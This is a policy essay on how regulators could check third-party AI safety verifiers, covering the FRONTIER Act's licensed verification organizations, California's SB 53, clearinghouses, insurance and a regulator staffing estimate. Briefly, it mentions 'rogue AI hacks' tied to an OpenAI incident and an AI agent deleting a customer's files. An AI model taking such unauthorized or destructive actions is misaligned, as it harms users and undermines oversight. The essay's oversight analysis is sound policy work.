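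Scale's policy chief said the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. It can do that only with chemists who can audit the answer key. Scale also helped make Humanity's Last Exam, whose answer key has many errors in chemistry and biology. DualChem may be much better, but if its key had as many errors, the leading models would be closer to the highest possible score than they appear. Scale is an awkward partner for a neutral test because Meta owns 49% of it and some of its other customers develop models. CAISSI needs enough expertise to find an error that favors one of them, whether or not anyone intended it. The collaboration is a sensible use of Scale's capacity, and keeping the questions private makes it harder for models to memorize the answers. It isn't clear from FedScoop's account whether CAISSI has used the benchmark in its own evaluations.

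### Licensed verifiers in Congress and the states

Several American proposals call for licensing *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies that check AI developers. One is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a US House of Representatives discussion draft that appeared in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of CAISI would have licensed the IVOs, and large developers would have had to hire one. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the approach. More than 200 state legislators objected to the draft's limits on state laws.

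In July the sponsors introduced a shorter successor, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

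Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). A developer would need an IVO if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety practices were adequate. It would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften a conclusion before the regulator saw it. The IVO would also have to describe any limits on its access.

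The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding every element of the applicant's plan adequate, including its benchmarks and its staff's qualifications. The office might have to show, before revoking a license, that technology had made the firm's methods obsolete or that a model the firm verified was unacceptably risky. The bill defines risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Expert panels could advise on these judgments, but the office's own staff would have to know what to ask a panel and when.

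Under the bill, the Under Secretary could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and could see the unredacted report and the material behind it. These are strong powers, but a licensed IVO would also do the second assessment. The bill doesn't require government staff to redo any of the work, as PCAOB inspectors in effect do when they review an auditor's evidence. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) mentions no budget or minimum staff for the new office. It does describe an annual report by Congress's auditors on the market for IVOs, which might reveal a shortage of verifiers but probably not a bad assessment.

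Lawsuits would seldom expose a careless verifier either. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, says that verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Yet the bill protects a licensed verifier from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except when the verifier's willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. One argument for this protection is that a small nonprofit couldn't insure itself against a disaster costing billions. But with it, accountability depends mainly on the threat of losing a license, which requires a regulator able to recognize poor work.

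Competition might help, since King expects developers to avoid IVOs with a reputation for incompetence, but developers also have a reason to avoid strict ones. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this the main objection to IVOs, because under most of the proposals the developer chooses and pays the verifier. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, however, quotes an industry complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Oversight also depends on records, because a regulator can't re-perform a test if nobody saved the model snapshot. Germer (2026), writing from an accountant's perspective in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, thinks oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late unless developers keep records as events happen.

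States have moved faster. Connecticut will let its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot. Certification by an IVO would help a company in court without fully shielding it. California's governor signed two bills in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. One sets out how third-party organizations can verify compliance with state law, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence. Buyers can use a register to find auditors, but it can identify bad ones only if state staff examine the auditors' work or investigate complaints.

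### Other ways to choose and check verifiers

A regulator could stop developers from choosing their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and fund the system through fees from companies that opt in. Developers then couldn't reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. The clearinghouse could also assign a different auditor to the same developer the next year, who might notice problems the first one missed.

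In Gujarat, India, industrial plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on an experiment with 473 plants. For some of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had independent teams repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

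Random assignment also does not make an honest auditor more skilled. A second team can check a pollution audit by measuring the pollution again, but a clearinghouse would need evaluators who can judge whether an AI test was strong enough. If joining is voluntary, the developers with the most to hide may stay out.

For cyber risks, the government could hire testers itself. A June 2026 executive order directed the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to set the classified standard for powerful models and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the position to catch its errors. It recommends using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors because they don't depend on developers for money and already have cleared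 staff and secure buildings. The NSA's specialists could then check the centers' assessments and the centers could check the NSA's standard, but the public could check neither because the tests would be classified.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, proposes that the government back outside evaluators who work inside the labs all year and investigate incidents. He argues that the American government lacks the talent to do this itself and that lab employees would stop talking if officials sat among them. The evaluators would see decisions about training that no test of a finished model can reveal, but working alongside a safety team may make them reluctant to embarrass it. Leicht suggests rotating them, and concedes that the government would still need staff to oversee them, which he thinks is easier than overseeing the training of a model. That is true only if the government has some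 other source of information. With one evaluator in each lab, a regulator would learn of the evaluator's mistakes mainly from the lab, which has no reason to report mistakes in its favor. A second team, with access to the same logs for a week or two each year, could provide a check.

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer checking their risks would lose its own money if it misjudged them. Miles Brundage, who founded a nonprofit to promote AI auditing, hopes that insurers will demand audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). However, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never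 developed a way to verify clients' security.

Claims would also be a slow way to judge a verifier's quality. Suppose a client has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic claim each year if its verifier is careful and a 0.3% chance if its verifier is careless. The chance of going ten years without a claim would be 99% with the careful verifier and 97% with the careless one. An insurer with only these records couldn't tell the two verifiers apart, although a catastrophic claim is three times as likely with the careless one. To inspect their work, the insurer would have to employ engineers with the same expertise that a regulator lacks. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, smaller losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files.

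### Reading developers' reports in California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, relies mostly on reports that developers write. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the law's heavier duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They must publish a safety framework. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027.

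According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the idea behind the law is that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, because they hold most of the expertise. Public bodies then verify what the companies say. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and says that California needs a stronger system of evaluation, better information about serious incidents and a good way to decide which reports deserve attention first.

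So far SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. A developer must disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it can say that it used none. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without compulsory outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reported in September that the law also did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident. Later that month the governor ordered state agencies to develop further safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

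Under this system, an outside researcher who reads the published summary or a lab employee who knows what it leaves out is most likely to notice a bad evaluator. The Office of Emergency Services could also do so if it had the staff. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined that office. Another of its writers now works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is at OpenAI. A single expert can considerably improve the questions an agency asks, but needs colleagues who can follow up on the answers.

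The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on AI developers, such as safety reports, audits or incident reporting. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. If the federal office were too small to check its verifiers, states would have trouble compensating with their own rules, and an attorney general would need to hire technical staff to know when a report justified a lawsuit.

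### How many people a regulator would need

The PCAOB's example suggests a rough way to size an AI regulator. Suppose ten developers each undergo two audits a year and the regulator re-performs a tenth of every audit. Ten is probably high for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, since a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office speaks of a "handful of companies". The other inputs are guesses that a regulator would replace with its own:

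- An audit takes ten people three months. At 140 productive hours a month each, that is 4,200 hours.
- Re-performing a tenth takes 420 hours.
- Getting access and learning the verifier's software takes 180 hours.
- Reading the whole report, following up the developer's repairs and writing up the findings takes 200 hours.

The regulator therefore spends 800 hours on each audit. For 20 audits a year, with 1,680 productive hours per person, it needs:

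20 × 800 / 1,680 ≈ 9.5 people

The size of the audit and the number of developers both matter a lot.

| Hours in each audit | Regulator's staff for 5 developers | Regulator's staff for 10 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| 4,200 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| 12,600 | 9.8 | 19.5 |

Licenses, incident reports and management would require about six more people, for a total of 16 in the middle case with ten developers. At $300,000 each, including benefits and overheads, the 16 would cost $4.8 million a year, almost half of CAISSI's budget. At $600,000 each, which might still be less than a lab would offer, they would cost $9.6 million. The regulator should also stagger the developers' due dates, because checking all ten reports in the same two months would take 29 people instead of ten.

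A regulator that redoes a tenth of a verifier's work can still miss a bad verifier. Suppose an audit consists of 40 pieces of work, four of which are badly flawed, and the regulator redoes four at random. If its staff recognize 90% of the flawed pieces they check, they have a 32% chance of finding at least one. Over four such audits, or two years with one client, the chance rises to 79%. Less expert staff who recognize only half would have a 57% chance over the same two years. The regulator can improve these odds by choosing the work that matters most, as the PCAOB does, while keeping some random checks so that verifiers can't predict its choices.

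Finding qualified people may be harder than paying them. The 20 audits would occupy 50 full-time specialists, so verifiers and the regulator's ten reviewers would together need 60. If only 40 qualified people worked outside the labs, they could complete and check about 13 audits a year (40 × 1,680 / 5,000), and most developers would get one audit instead of two. The shortage would probably lead to proposals to drop the regulator's checks, which would let all 40 work for verifiers and complete 16 audits a year, but nobody would re-perform any of them.

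Rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the group further. If 60 people had the skills but half had recently worked for a lab or still held its shares, the remaining 30 could complete and check ten audits a year, one per developer. A regulator could relax the rule by letting former lab employees audit their old employer's competitors, but a grudge or a hope of returning might still influence them. The regulator could also audit the two or three most capable developers twice a year and the others once.

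The shortage may ease if the law creates steady work. Leicht thinks official recognition would help evaluators recruit, and King expects former lab engineers and experts from public institutes to set up IVOs. But if those experts come from CAISI or AISI, the IVOs will weaken the bodies that ought to check them. The regulator would do better to hire its reviewers before it issues the first licenses, while IVOs are still too small to outbid it for every candidate.
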